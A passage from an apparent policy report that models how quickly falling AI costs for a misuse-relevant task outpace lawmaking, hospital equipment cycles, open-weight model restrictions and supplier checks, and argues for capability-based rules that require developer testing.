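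Some protections take longer than a few months to put in place. Suppose a new law needs two years from proposal to enforcement, and a hospital replaces its equipment every five years. If the cost of the task falls 13-fold a year, the law takes effect when the task costs $59, and the hospital is still using old equipment when the task costs almost nothing. Regulators then need the rules in place before the capability appears, and the hospital has to isolate equipment that it cannot update. A cost decline that slows with age doesn't help much for a new capability, since the task would still cost only $28 after two years.

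If the cost of the task falls fivefold a year, a law that takes two years to enforce still comes before mass use, because the task costs $400 by then. But the task becomes cheap before the hospital finishes replacing its equipment. At a log rate of 0.51, the task still costs hundreds or thousands of dollars when both measures take effect, so ordinary legislation and replacement cycles could cope with casual misuse. They would not stop a well-funded attacker, who could have paid $10,000 on the first day. If the cost levels off near $59, price remains a modest barrier to attacking thousands of targets at once but hardly protects a single target.

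Restricting the models themselves works only before release, because nobody can recall a published file. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) that it was already too late to keep powerful offensive cyber tools from malicious users. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A US ban would also have had limited reach, since the strongest open-weight models come from China.

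Regulators have more time where a capability needs something besides a model. If misuse requires unusual materials or synthetic DNA, governments can oversee the few companies that supply them, and that check still works when the AI's advice costs nothing. Pilz and colleagues say biotechnology may favour the attacker, because a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design. They recommend that governments act early on such capabilities. Governments should therefore set up checks on suppliers before the first model reaches the capability, since every later date in the projection assumes that such a model already exists.

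Cheap AI also helps people defend against it. A small business that could never pay $10,000 for a security review can pay $10 for one every week. But a review only helps if someone repairs the weaknesses it finds, and the business may have no one who can. An attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, so the benefit of cheap reviews depends on how much of the repair work AI can also do.

Any rule based on cost or computing power needs frequent revision, as the supercomputer limits did. The American government raised the civilian limit 27-fold in six years to keep up with faster computers. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of reaching a fixed AI score would fall 27-fold in about 15 months. A rule that defines the capability itself, and requires developers to test for it, does not go out of date when the price changes, though the tests must keep up with new ways of using the models.
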